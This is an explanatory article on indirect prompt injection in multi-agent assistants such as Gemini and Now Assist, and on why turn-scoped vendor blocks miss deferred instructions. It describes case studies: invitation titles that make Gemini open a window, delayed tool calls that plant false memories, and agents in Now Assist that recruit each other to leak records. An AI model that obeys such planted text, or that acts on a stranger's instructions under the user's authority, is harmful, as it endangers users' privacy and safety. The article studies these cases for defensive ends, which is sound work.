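# Why deferred and conditional instructions get past rules that block cross-agent actions in AI assistants

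## How an assistant with several agents works, and how outside text can steer it

AI assistants such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are programs built around a large language model. Besides answering questions, they send email, change calendars, save notes about their users and operate household devices. While doing this, they read a lot of text that neither the user nor the vendor wrote, such as incoming mail, shared documents and the titles of meeting invitations. This text can contain instructions, and the language model sometimes follows them.

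Vendors therefore block certain actions while an assistant is handling outside text. Security researchers have found that some of these blocks can miss an instruction to act later or after some event has occurred. This gap is hard to understand without knowing which part of an assistant reads which text, and whose authority it uses for each action.

### From a question to an answer

One model with every tool attached could answer "What is on my calendar?", but Google Cloud's developer guidance warns that as a single agent gets more tools, it becomes slower and more likely to pick the wrong tool or fail to finish the task. Large assistants therefore divide the work among agents, components that each serve one domain through their own tools. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a security study of Gemini by outside researchers, describes this division. A language model,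 the orchestrator, talks to the user, plans the work and calls the agents. Gemini's agents include those for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home. The calendar agent's tools can list, create, change and delete events.

A model can delete an event only by making a tool call, which is a request that software carry out an operation. Google's developer guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, describes the sequence. The application sends the model the user's message along with the developer's description of each available function, which gives its name, purpose and parameters. The model replies with the name of a function and the values to fill in, and the application's own code runs the function. The application then returns the result to the model, which writes an answer for the user. In one of the guide's examples, the model responds to a request for romantic lighting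 by calling a light-setting function with the brightness at 25 and the colour at "warm". Because ordinary software runs the function, a vendor can put a fixed check between the model's request and the operation.

The calendar question goes through the same process. The table tracks the orchestrator's context, which is all the text the model is given to produce its next output.

| What happens | Text added to the orchestrator's context | Who wrote that text |
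|---|---|---|
| The user sends the question | The question, placed after the vendor's standing instructions | The user and the vendor |
| The orchestrator calls the calendar agent | The request to the agent | The model |
| The calendar agent makes a tool call, and the calendar software returns the events | None, because the agent works in a private context | |
| The agent passes its output to the orchestrator | Times, places and titles of events | Whoever created each event |
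| The orchestrator answers the user | The answer | The model, drawing on the titles |

The private context in the third row is a deliberate precaution. According to Nassi and colleagues, an agent in Gemini shares only its output with the orchestrator, and only the orchestrator can start other agents. But whenever the user asks about the calendar, the output has to include event titles to be useful, so text written by whoever created an event reaches the orchestrator.

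### Turns, sessions and memory

All five rows of the table belong to one turn, which is one user message and everything the assistant does in response to it. Within a turn, the model may call several functions, either at the same time or one after another. When the user then asks "And on Friday?", a new turn begins.

Text from earlier turns usually stays in the model's context. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the interface keeps no record between requests, so the developer sends the whole conversation again each time. A feature now in beta lets Anthropic store the conversation for a short while instead. An event title that entered the context in the first turn is normally still there in the fifth, unless the conversation is long and the software has replaced older text with a summary to save room.

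A session is the whole conversation. *Conversational Context*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, defines it as a single ongoing interaction, with its messages and actions in chronological order. Long-term memory is a separate store the assistant can search in later sessions. In Gemini, it includes facts the user has asked the assistant to keep, which Google labels "Saved Info", and information from the user's files, emails and meetings. Text that gets into this store can influence an assistant long after the user has closed the conversation it arrived in.

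### Instructions and data in one sequence

Conventional software has reliable ways to stop data from acting as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. For years attackers typed fragments of SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Parameterised queries solved the problem. The programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the user's text, and the database engine never interprets that text as a command.

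A language model has no such slot. Its input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and all it does is predict the next one. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, shows how software turns a conversation into this form. The software takes a list of messages, each labeled with a role such as user or assistant, joins them into one sequence, and inserts special tokens to mark who is speaking. The assistant's reply continues the same sequence, so if the software leaves out the marker that opens the reply, the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

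These markers are also supposed to show which text takes priority. The vendor's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep to this ranking internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they applied it to text whose style didn't match its marker, it mostly identified the role that the text sounded like. So a model can internally represent a sentence phrased like a user's request as a user's request, even though the software has correctly labelled it as tool output.

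In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues measured the confusion before the model had produced any output, so it cannot be a by-product of the model's compliance.

*ASIDE* (2025) starts from the premise that fine-tuning a standard architecture cannot enforce any separation between instructions and data. It proposes encoding tokens differently depending on which of the two they belong to.

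An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in untrusted content and the model then follows. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or the vendor could have written. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction into the assistant. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invites as content that can contain indirect injections. In an example from David C, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to approve the application, and the recruiter's screening system obeys it.

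Models have become much harder to fool in this way. In June 2026, the software developer Simon Willison, who tracks such attacks, reported on a public challenge to extract secrets from an assistant by sending it email. About 6,000 attempts failed. Willison was impressed but still advised against any deployment in which a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because those failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

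### The confused deputy

Following a stranger's instruction can do harm when the program that follows it has authority the stranger lacks. Security engineers described this mismatch long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the debugging output replace the billing records.

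Nothing had malfunctioned. Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's role as a deputy with two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who ran it. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file, so it mixed them up.

Hardy also considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to the system directory, but some users had good reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to add each new one to the list. Meanwhile, the general rule for opening files grew to fourteen logical operators. New permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke programs that had worked. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users can pass the compiler only capabilities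 for permissions they already have.

An orchestrator is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's permissions over mail, calendar and home, and it processes text from people who have none of those permissions. David C sees a large difference, which is that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". A compiler's programmer knows which line of code writes the statistics and which writes the user's output, and can give each the right authority. A language model has no separate lines to label in this way, because each output depends on the whole context. David C therefore puts more weight on fixed limits on the model's actions than on keeping malicious text away from it.

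### The invitation and the window

Nassi and colleagues showed how these pieces work together in an attack on their own Gemini accounts. A stranger sends the user a meeting invitation whose title contains an instruction to open a window. When the user asks what is on the calendar, the calendar agent reads the title and passes it to the orchestrator with the other events. The orchestrator follows the instruction and calls the home agent, which opens a motorised window in the user's home.

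The stranger controls only the wording of the invitation. The user controls the questions, the calendar's settings and which devices to connect. The vendor controls the orchestrator, the agents and the software that carries out tool calls. The user asks an ordinary question and gets an ordinary answer, but a window also opens without anyone in the house having asked for it.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that the attacker needs a laptop, the user's email address and less than a day of preparation, but no expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. The invitation must also reach the user's calendar, which depends on the user's settings. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists one option that adds invitations from everyone and another that adds them only from known senders. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) defines known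 senders to include people at the user's company, people in the user's contacts and people the user has dealt with before. With the second option, an invitation from anyone else still arrives by email but appears on the calendar only after the user accepts it.

Nassi and colleagues expected most users to have a permissive setting, but that assumption is now out of date. According to *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page that the scheduling company Calendly updated in September 2026, Google Calendar by default automatically adds only events from people the user has already interacted with. The example therefore works only if the user has the permissive setting or accepts the invitation. A stricter setting gives less protection against a spouse, an employer or a former friend, all of whom Nassi and colleagues list as plausible attackers. It also doesn't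 affect email, where the subject line can carry an instruction just as an event title can.

The harm an attacker can do depends on which agents the orchestrator can call. With the calendar agent alone, an instruction in an event title can add or delete events, which Nassi and colleagues rate as a minor operational impact. It can also make the assistant give the user abuse, spam or a phishing link. They rate the privacy impact of phishing as critical, though the attack succeeds only if the user enters confidential details. Opening a window in the user's home doesn't depend on the user making that mistake. They rate its effect on safety as severe, because a burglar could climb in, and its effect on privacy as critical, because someone outside could photograph the user. The calendar agent has no tool that opens windows, so the attack works only because the orchestrator reads the output of one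 agent and can then call another.

A cross-agent action is one that an agent takes because of content another agent has read. Each crossing puts another agent's tools within reach of whoever wrote, for example, an invitation's title, so the danger grows with every service a user connects. Vendors can block some operations entirely. Google, for instance, lists unlocking a door among the things Gemini cannot do with security devices. But an assistant that could never cross between agents would be of little use, since people want it to read an invitation and then email the other guests.

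A vendor that wants to stop only the harmful cross-agent actions has to tell them apart from the useful ones, and the tool call itself gives little help. In Google's guide for developers, a call consists of a type, a function name and a set of arguments. A call to open the window looks the same whether the user asked for it or a stranger's title prompted it. To tell the two apart, a check must look at the history of the conversation. David C quotes a principle from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the example, the assistant would lose control of the window as soon as it read the stranger's title. The principle does not specify when the assistant should get that control back, although the title stays in the context in later turns.

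## The rules vendors set on actions that cross from one agent to another

David C quotes the principle that an assistant's privileges should drop while it processes a stranger's text. To enforce this in software, a vendor has to decide exactly which facts the software will check, which actions it will then stop, and when the restriction will end.

A fixed check of this kind is a rule-based mitigation. It allows an action, blocks it or prompts the user about it, based on conditions people wrote in advance. A detector trained on past examples instead estimates whether text is malicious.

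*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how Google applies such checks through a policy engine, software that operates outside the model's reasoning. When the model requests an action, such as sending an email, the engine intercepts the request before the action happens. Its decision can depend on the action's risk, the current context and earlier actions, including whether the agent recently processed untrusted data. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and requires confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. In another, it stops the agent from sending email externally if the agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

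The engine can apply the spending rule from the price alone, but the email rule requires a record of earlier events, and someone has to decide how recent an event must be to count as "just" having happened.

The table lists four kinds of vendor rules that affect cross-agent actions. Vendors rarely publish their rules in this much detail, so the conditions come partly from their documents and partly from what researchers inferred by testing products.

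| Rule | What the software checks | What it forbids | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-scoped block | Whether untrusted content entered the context in the present turn | Calls to sensitive tools, such as those that open the user's mail | When the user's next message begins a new turn |
| Orchestrator-only starts | Which component is trying to start an agent | A start by anything except the orchestrator | Never |
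| Chain limit | The number or sequence of calls so far | A call that exceeds the limit or completes a forbidden sequence | When the counting period ends, which may be one run of the model or a number of minutes |
| Confirmation | Whether the vendor classes the action as risky | Carrying out the action without the user's approval | When the user approves that action |

### Blocking sensitive tools for one turn

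The security researcher Johann Rehberger came across the turn-scoped block in November 2023, while testing Google's assistant Bard, now called Gemini. The assistant reached other services through components called Extensions. *Google Gemini*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that when the assistant processed content containing an injected instruction, it ran four Extensions in one go, including those for flights and hotels. The Workspace Extension, which opens the user's emails and documents, did not run.

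Rehberger inferred that once untrusted data has entered the context, Gemini will not call certain tools for the rest of that turn. This rule is turn-scoped, meaning it depends only on what happened in the current turn. It protects the most important data, because none of the Extensions that did run gave access to personal information. Rehberger noted that other vendors had not yet adopted anything similar.

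A rule like this is easy to run, since the software has to store only one fact and can discard it when the user next writes. It also inconveniences the user little. If the rule works as Rehberger inferred, Gemini would refuse a single request to read an email and find the document it mentions, but the user could ask for the document in the next message. An injected instruction can also be deferred until the next message.

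Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the assistant may not start other agents or add to its long-term memory after using a tool that brings in external data. They don't say when the restriction ends. If it lasted for the whole session, a user who asked about their calendar could not then have the assistant turn on a light without some form of override.

### Reserving the right to start agents

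Gemini allows only its orchestrator to call agents. This rule has no time limit because it depends on which component makes the call. An event title may mislead the calendar agent, but that agent cannot start the home agent. Each agent also has a private context, so any text it reads but leaves out of its output stays there. Nassi and colleagues say the purpose is to prevent automatic chains of agents.

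The rule does not protect the orchestrator itself. If an event title causes the orchestrator to call the home agent, the call satisfies the rule because it comes from the permitted component. As with Hardy's compiler, the software checks which program is acting but has no information about whose instructions the action carries out.

### Limiting chains of tool calls

Nassi and colleagues suggest two limits on chains, which are series of tool calls that the assistant makes without hearing from the user in between. Only one agent could start in each run of the model, and every tool after the first from that agent would require confirmation. The confirmation rule would catch an instruction that makes the assistant read the calendar and then delete an event. It would also interrupt a user who asks to move tomorrow's meeting, because the assistant has to look the meeting up before changing it.

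Google has chaining policies but has not published their contents. ServiceNow, which sells software that companies use to handle IT problems and other internal requests, has published some of the limits for its AI product, Now Assist. Its *Now Assist AI agents reference*, updated in October 2025, gives a default limit of seven consecutive uses of the same tool. The software also aborts new runs if matching runs have created records 50 times, or updated a record five times, within 15 minutes.

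ServiceNow intends the 15-minute limits to catch agents stuck in a loop. They would also cap the damage from an injection that made an agent repeat an action, but a single harmful call is well within all of them.

A rule about sequences could be more precise, for example by forbidding an assistant to open a window directly after reading an invitation. But somebody has to think of each dangerous sequence. Hardy ran into this problem with the list of protected files, and Díaz and colleagues acknowledge it for policy engines, which they say are hard to scale to a wide range of actions.

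### Asking the user

Even a well-chosen sequence rule runs into cases where the same calls can be good or bad. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked the agent to send a colleague a summary, or an attacker may be stealing the document. A simple fixed rule has trouble telling these cases apart, but the user usually knows which one it is.

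Confirmation lets the user decide whether an action goes ahead. In an example from Google's June 2025 account of its defences, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, displays their details and asks the user to confirm before it deletes them. After Nassi and colleagues disclosed their attacks, Google extended confirmations to potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, several applications or device control. Google's reply, which Nassi and colleagues print in full, does not list the individual actions that require confirmation.

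Microsoft also relies on user confirmation where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an attack by other means. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it (Microsoft, 2025). The company accepts that this makes the product less convenient. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft describes checking risky actions with the user as its "last line of defense".

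Asking for approval is inconvenient, so vendors have a reason to ask only when it matters. Quinney (2026), in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, describes how Google does this in a tool for building automated workflows. An administrator can require approval for every step whose results people outside the organisation could see, or write rules that block a step or ask for confirmation depending on what data the workflow has used and who will see the output.

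Asking the user to confirm an action protects them only if the software then does what they think they approved. If the user misunderstands the question, or the software applies their answer to the wrong action, the confirmation can authorize something they did not intend to allow.

### What Google has published, and why vendors like rules

Google's account of June 2025 lists five layers of defence for Gemini:

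- Classifiers, which are trained models, look for malicious instructions in material such as emails and files and filter them out.
- "Security thought reinforcement" surrounds the content with reminders to the model to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions.
- Software refuses to display images from external addresses and removes suspicious links from answers.
- The confirmation framework asks the user before certain actions.
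- Notifications tell the user when a defence has dealt with a threat.

Only the confirmation framework directly restricts tool calls. The reminders work only if the model follows them, and the notifications arrive after the event. The list doesn't mention the turn-scoped block that Rehberger observed, or any other limit on which tool may follow another.

A later account, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), does include such limits. It groups tool-chaining policies with user confirmation and link cleaning as deterministic defences, which apply fixed logic. A central Policy Engine holds the settings for tool calls, links and chains. When a new attack appears, Google's staff can change a setting instead of waiting to retrain a model. Gavish calls these changes "point fixes" and gives the example of a filter that removes text matching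 a specified pattern.

Rules are attractive partly because they are fast and predictable. Díaz and colleagues point out that engineers can test and audit a policy engine, and that it limits the worst an agent can do even when an attack has taken over the model's reasoning. Nassi and colleagues note that simple checks are also often easier to build than classifiers and less vulnerable to attacks that fool trained models.

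A fixed check can work without relying on the model's judgment. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a tool receives arguments from the model but can also receive settings from the developer. A tool that queries a database can compare the model's request with a policy in those settings, so an injection that changes the request does not change the policy.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences because of what it calls their "hard guarantees", though each guarantee covers a particular attack, not prompt injection in general. Rehberger reported that an injection could make a Microsoft assistant leak data through an image URL. Microsoft blocked that route in software and then blocked related ones, such as certain untrusted links. An injection might still mislead the model, but it could no longer get data out by those routes. Microsoft describes deterministic detection of the injections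 themselves as an open research problem.

Nassi and colleagues estimated the effect of a fuller set of restrictions, which combined private contexts, chain limits and confirmations with simple checks on agents' inputs and outputs, and with a comparison of what the assistant would do with and without the outside content. They judged that these would reduce the likelihood of the attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely", and the risk from the opened window from critical to medium. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not test results. They also assumed that getting past the combination would take a cluster of specialised processors and possibly months of preparation.

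That assumption looks too generous, at least for the defences Google deployed, which were a different set. SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, reported a way around those defences to Google on 17 August 2025. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes finding the bypass by trial and error.

### Telling a block from a refusal or a classifier

Outside observers often can't tell whether a rule stopped an attack. If an injected instruction tells an assistant to open a window and the window stays shut, the cause could be a hard block, where ordinary software rejects the call or withholds the tool from the model. It could also be a trained refusal, where the tool is available but the model has learned not to follow such instructions. Or a classifier may have flagged the content as malicious, and the software then removed it or cancelled the response.

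The best evidence is the vendor's own log. If the model requested the call and the software didn't run it, a check stopped it. If the model had the tool and read the instruction but made no request, the model itself declined. If the instruction is missing from the model's context, something filtered it out earlier. Outside researchers rarely have such logs, so they change one thing at a time and watch what happens:

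| Observation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rewording the instruction never helps, but changing the tool or waiting for a new turn does | Hard block |
| Success varies with the wording or between identical attempts, and the assistant otherwise uses the content normally | Trained refusal |
| A security warning appears, or the assistant leaves out one email and summarises the rest | Classifier |

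According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini warns the user that the content has security risks, and either answers without the suspicious part or does not use the content at all.

A hard block best explains Rehberger's 2023 result. The assistant ran several Extensions during the attack, so the injected text had reached the model and the model was following it. A classifier that removed the text, or a model that generally refused injected instructions, would have prevented all of those calls. The test does not rule out that Google had trained or instructed the model to treat the Workspace Extension differently from the others.

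SafeBreach's evidence is harder to interpret. In its tests of Gemini's newer defences, the older delayed technique failed every time, while the same action worked when the user asked for it. The researcher inferred that a check was probably comparing the requested action with the latest exchange between user and assistant. Results this consistent suggest a fixed check, but a well-trained model could also produce them over a limited number of attempts. Google later told SafeBreach that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, a change that an outside observer could easily have mistaken for a new rule.

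A product's name is not a reliable guide to whether it relies on a model's judgement or on deterministic checks. Google's Chrome browser includes a "user alignment critic", a separate model that vets the browsing agent's actions and that Google isolates from untrusted content. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action and can veto it, so its judgement looks like a hard block from outside. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes a "semantic policy engine" that compares tool calls with the user's intent and with rules in plain language. Comparing them with intent presumably requires a model too, despite the word "policy". Yet the "Semantic Gateway" in another Google design applies deterministic checks, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*.

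A trained refusal or a classifier may miss some fraction of any kind of attack. A hard block stops every action that meets its condition, provided the software works, but has no effect on other actions.

### Now Assist and the immediate form of the attack

In tests of ServiceNow's Now Assist, where the limits between agents were weaker, Aaron Costello found that agents could enlist one another to carry out an attacker's instruction (The Hacker News, November 2025). Costello was then head of research at AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software.

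AppOmni traces this to three defaults. All the language models that customers could choose supported "agent discovery", the search for another agent able to help with a task. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to that team. But for one of these channels, ServiceNow's *Agentic conversations in Virtual Agent* (July 2025) says that administrators must manually enable agents to make them discoverable. The two accounts may refer to different steps, since an administrator also has to choose to publish an agent.

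In Costello's main test, a user with few privileges could create support tickets but could not read other people's. The user created a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy text from a restricted ticket. An administrator then had an agent categorise the new ticket, a harmless job that required reading the description. Copying the text went beyond that agent's job, so the system brought in a second agent that could read and update records. The second agent copied the restricted text into the user's ticket, where the user could read it.

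The agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

Now Assist had a central component for delegating work. When an agent needed help, an engine passed the task on and a part called the Orchestrator looked for another agent suited to it. Starting every agent through one central component therefore provides little safety if that component will find an agent for any task an injected instruction describes.

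ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello also told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", but found this alarming because customers could easily overlook the settings.

Customers could already have made the attack much harder. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for this problem, recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, so that a user reviews each action first, and putting harmless agents in separate teams from powerful ones. A setting that overrides supervision was off by default. By April 2026, ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* also described limits on an agent's roles while it uses tools, and Now Assist Guardian, which monitors for prompt injection.

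Costello's attack needed only one routine request from the administrator, and the agents then carried it out immediately. Gemini's rules stopped immediate attacks like this. In Rehberger's test, the assistant did not open the user's mail or documents in the same turn that it read the attacker's text. SafeBreach likewise says that, during the research on calendar invitations, Google's limits prevented an injection from instantly starting an unrelated agent.

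The rules had no such effect on injections that only changed the assistant's words, because the assistant can put abuse or a false message in its answer without another tool call. But they did change how Nassi and colleagues had to open the window. It stayed shut after the user asked about the calendar, until the user sent another message.

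## Deferred instructions: why a rule about the present turn misses them

Delaying the invitation's instruction by one turn was enough to get the window opened. A turn-scoped rule applies only in the turn when the assistant reads the outside text, but the model still has that text in later turns.

### Acting later

A deferred instruction is an injected instruction to act in a later turn. Suppose an instruction enters the context in turn *t* and specifies a tool call in turn *t* + *k*. The instruction is immediate if *k* is 0 and deferred if *k* is 1 or more. The definition concerns only timing, so the tool, the harm and the permissions can be identical in both cases.

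Someone who writes an instruction into an invitation days in advance cannot know how the conversation will go, so they usually tie the instruction to an event instead of a turn number. The simplest such event is the user's next message, whatever it contains. Most deferred instructions are therefore also conditional. The condition creates a separate problem, because the assistant can take a user's reply as consent, but the delay alone gets the instruction past a rule that covers only the present turn.

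Conventional programs usually postpone an action by creating a timer or scheduled task, which other software can find and cancel. A deferred instruction to a language model creates no such task, because the model does nothing between turns. At each turn, the model produces its output from the whole context, including old text. In the first turn, the event described in the instruction has not happened yet. In the second, the context also contains the user's new message, so the unchanged instruction now applies.

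### A model with two turns

Let *u*(*t*) = 1 if the assistant reads untrusted content in turn *t*, and 0 otherwise. The turn-scoped rule denies a sensitive tool call in turn *t* when *u*(*t*) = 1.

Let *c*(*t*) = 1 if there is untrusted content anywhere in the context in turn *t*, whenever it arrived. As long as the software removes nothing from the context,

*c*(*t*) = max(*u*(1), *u*(2), …, *u*(*t*)).

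Once *c* has reached 1 it stays there, while *u* starts again at 0 with every new message. In the running example, the two values separate in the second turn:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Asks what is on the calendar | Sends another message that needs no outside content |
| *u*: does the assistant read untrusted content in this turn? | 1 | 0 |
| *c*: is the stranger's title in the context? | 1 | 1 |
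| What the rule does with a call to open the window | Denies it | Allows it |

The rule's record resets and the model's context does not. The dangerous turns are those in which *c*(*t*) = 1 and *u*(*t*) = 0.

The rule blocks every forbidden call that comes from an immediate instruction, because that call always falls in a turn where *u* = 1. It does not block a call that a deferred instruction triggers in a turn where *u* = 0, so the attacker does not have to make the instruction more persuasive or hide it better. A turn-scoped rule would be safe only if outside text could not influence later turns, and a language model provides no such guarantee.

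The gap grows as the conversation gets longer. If a user asks about the calendar and then sends eight messages that need no outside content, the rule is active in one of the nine turns, while the title is in the context for all nine. If the user instead asks about new email in every message, *u* stays at 1 and the rule keeps blocking the call until the first turn in which the assistant reads no outside content. The rule's protection therefore depends partly on how often the user asks for outside content.

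The order of events within a turn also matters. Opening a document is a sensitive call that may also bring untrusted content into the context. If the software sets *u* to 1 only when that content arrives, the rule can block later calls but not the one that opened the document.

### Reaching the user's documents one turn later

In November 2023, Rehberger found that Bard did not run its Workspace Extension in a turn where it had processed outside content. He then tested whether the block would hold in the following turn. He reported the result to Google that month and published it on Embrace The Red in 2024.

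In this test, the user asked Gemini about an email that contained a deferred instruction. Gemini answered without opening any documents. When the user asked another question, Gemini ran the Workspace Extension, found a document in the user's Drive that the user had not asked for, and brought its contents into the conversation. Rehberger concluded that the protection covered only the turn in which the assistant retrieves the untrusted data.

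This is still an inference from behaviour, and the comparison between the blocked and successful calls is not perfectly controlled. Some of the earlier attempts used an image instead of an email, and an instruction to act later necessarily differs in wording from an instruction to act now. But a general reluctance to use the Workspace Extension on a stranger's behalf would also have applied in the second turn, whereas a restriction that ends with the turn explains both results.

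Rehberger thought planting instructions was a fairly obvious idea. The open question had been whether an attacker could make the assistant use a protected tool without the user knowingly authorising it.

The immediate damage was small because only the user could read the document's text in the conversation, and Google had already fixed a flaw that let injected instructions send such text out in an image's URL. Rehberger warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to get data out, or if Google added Extensions that could write or post content. Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but Rehberger did not know how the company planned to address it.

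### Reaching long-term memory

By autumn 2024, Gemini had a tool of the kind Rehberger had warned about, which saved facts to long-term memory for paying subscribers. In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2025, Rehberger reports that the existing block appeared to cover this tool too. Gemini generally did not call it while processing untrusted data.

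A deferred instruction got past the block again. The user uploaded a document from an outside source and asked for a summary. Gemini wrote the summary and saved nothing to memory. After the user's next reply, it used the memory tool to store several false statements about the user, including a wrong age. Rehberger then asked Gemini about the user's age to confirm that it was using the false entry.

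In this case, Gemini reproduced the uploaded document's instruction in its summary. A check that looks for outside text only in files and tool outputs would miss this copy in the context, because the software labels it as something the assistant wrote.

The saved entry also outlasts the conversation. In a new session, *u* is 0 and the visible conversation contains no outside text, but the memory store can still add the attacker's statements to the context as facts about the user. Deferral therefore has to succeed only once, when the entry is saved, for the effect to continue indefinitely.

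Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google assessed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, though its ticket did not rule out a fix.

That assessment has some merit, because the user has to bring in a malicious document and then continue the conversation. Gemini also displays a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the page listing stored memories, so an attentive user could catch the change. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because a false entry can influence later conversations. He also thinks it is probably not difficult to get a user to continue a conversation. The likelihood might rise as models accept longer contexts, since users would find it harder to notice an instruction inside a long answer.

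Google's and Rehberger's positions differ partly because Google was rating the overall risk, while Rehberger was describing the harm to a person when the attack succeeds. A rare attack can be a serious problem for a particular user even if it is a minor one for a vendor with very many users.

Rehberger advised Google to ask for confirmation before saving any memory, and to require it before any sensitive tool runs once the context contains untrusted data. In the model, the second recommendation replaces *u*(*t*) with *c*(*t*), so the rule also covers untrusted data from earlier turns that is still in the context.

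### How text got from the calendar agent to the other agents

In the same month as Rehberger's second post, Nassi and colleagues reported to Google the attacks they would publish in August 2025. Fifteen months had passed since Google first heard of the technique. By then, Gemini could control household devices and open other apps on a phone, so a deferred instruction could do far more than fetch a document.

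Google kept the agents apart by giving them private contexts and allowing only the orchestrator to start agents. This separation failed because every agent has to return its output to the orchestrator, which can then start any other agent. The stranger's title therefore never had to travel directly from the calendar agent to the home agent.

Both restrictions worked as designed, and the call came in a turn when the assistant had read no outside text. The private contexts limited what each agent could read but did not stop the orchestrator from passing on a request a stranger had written.

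Nassi and colleagues list both among the defences that would reduce the risk, although they describe both as already in place during the attack. Any improvement would have to come from the other defences they list, such as the ban on starting agents after reading external data. If that ban ended with the turn, a deferred instruction would get past it in the same way.

### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

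The study covers three versions of the assistant: the Gemini web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. Nassi and colleagues used three kinds of untrusted content, namely calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They describe 14 scenarios and sort them by what the injected instruction can reach:

| Class | What the instruction reaches | Scenarios, with the study's risk rating |
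|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The assistant's answers in the current session | Abuse (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Facts saved for later sessions | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent | Opening a window (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
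| Automatic app invocation | Other applications on the user's phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), leaking meetings (very high), leaking emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

A worm, in the last row, is an attack that copies itself from one user to the next.

Every attack begins by getting text into the current session's context, and the later classes of attack use that text to reach something with more permissions. The last class goes furthest, because an application such as Zoom has its own permissions, including camera access. This class works only on Android, where Gemini has an agent that can launch other applications.

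Attacks that stayed within one agent could also be deferred. When the study's instruction made Gemini delete an event, the calendar agent read the malicious title and, after the user's next message, deleted the event itself. In the attack that leaked meeting titles, the assistant gathered the titles in one turn and sent them to an outside website in a later one. A limit on chains that resets each turn would have treated these steps as separate events.

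Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrate 14 attacks, but they describe experiments for only 11. They support the other three indirectly. For phishing, they argue from the spam experiment that a malicious link would work as well as a promotional one. They base their case for the worm on the experiment that leaked email data. For disinformation, they rely on Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory, which Nassi, Cohen and Yair also credit on the study's website.

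Some labels describe more than the tests showed. The leak of "emails" sent out the subject line of one message, and the leak of "meetings" sent out six titles. Locating the user meant inferring a rough position from the phone's internet address. For the lights experiment, the paper prints the instruction used for the window, so readers cannot check what the researchers sent.

### How the study arrives at its risk ratings

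Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for the car industry. They identify what the user has to lose and who might attack, analyse each threat, rate its risk, then rate it again assuming certain defences are in place.

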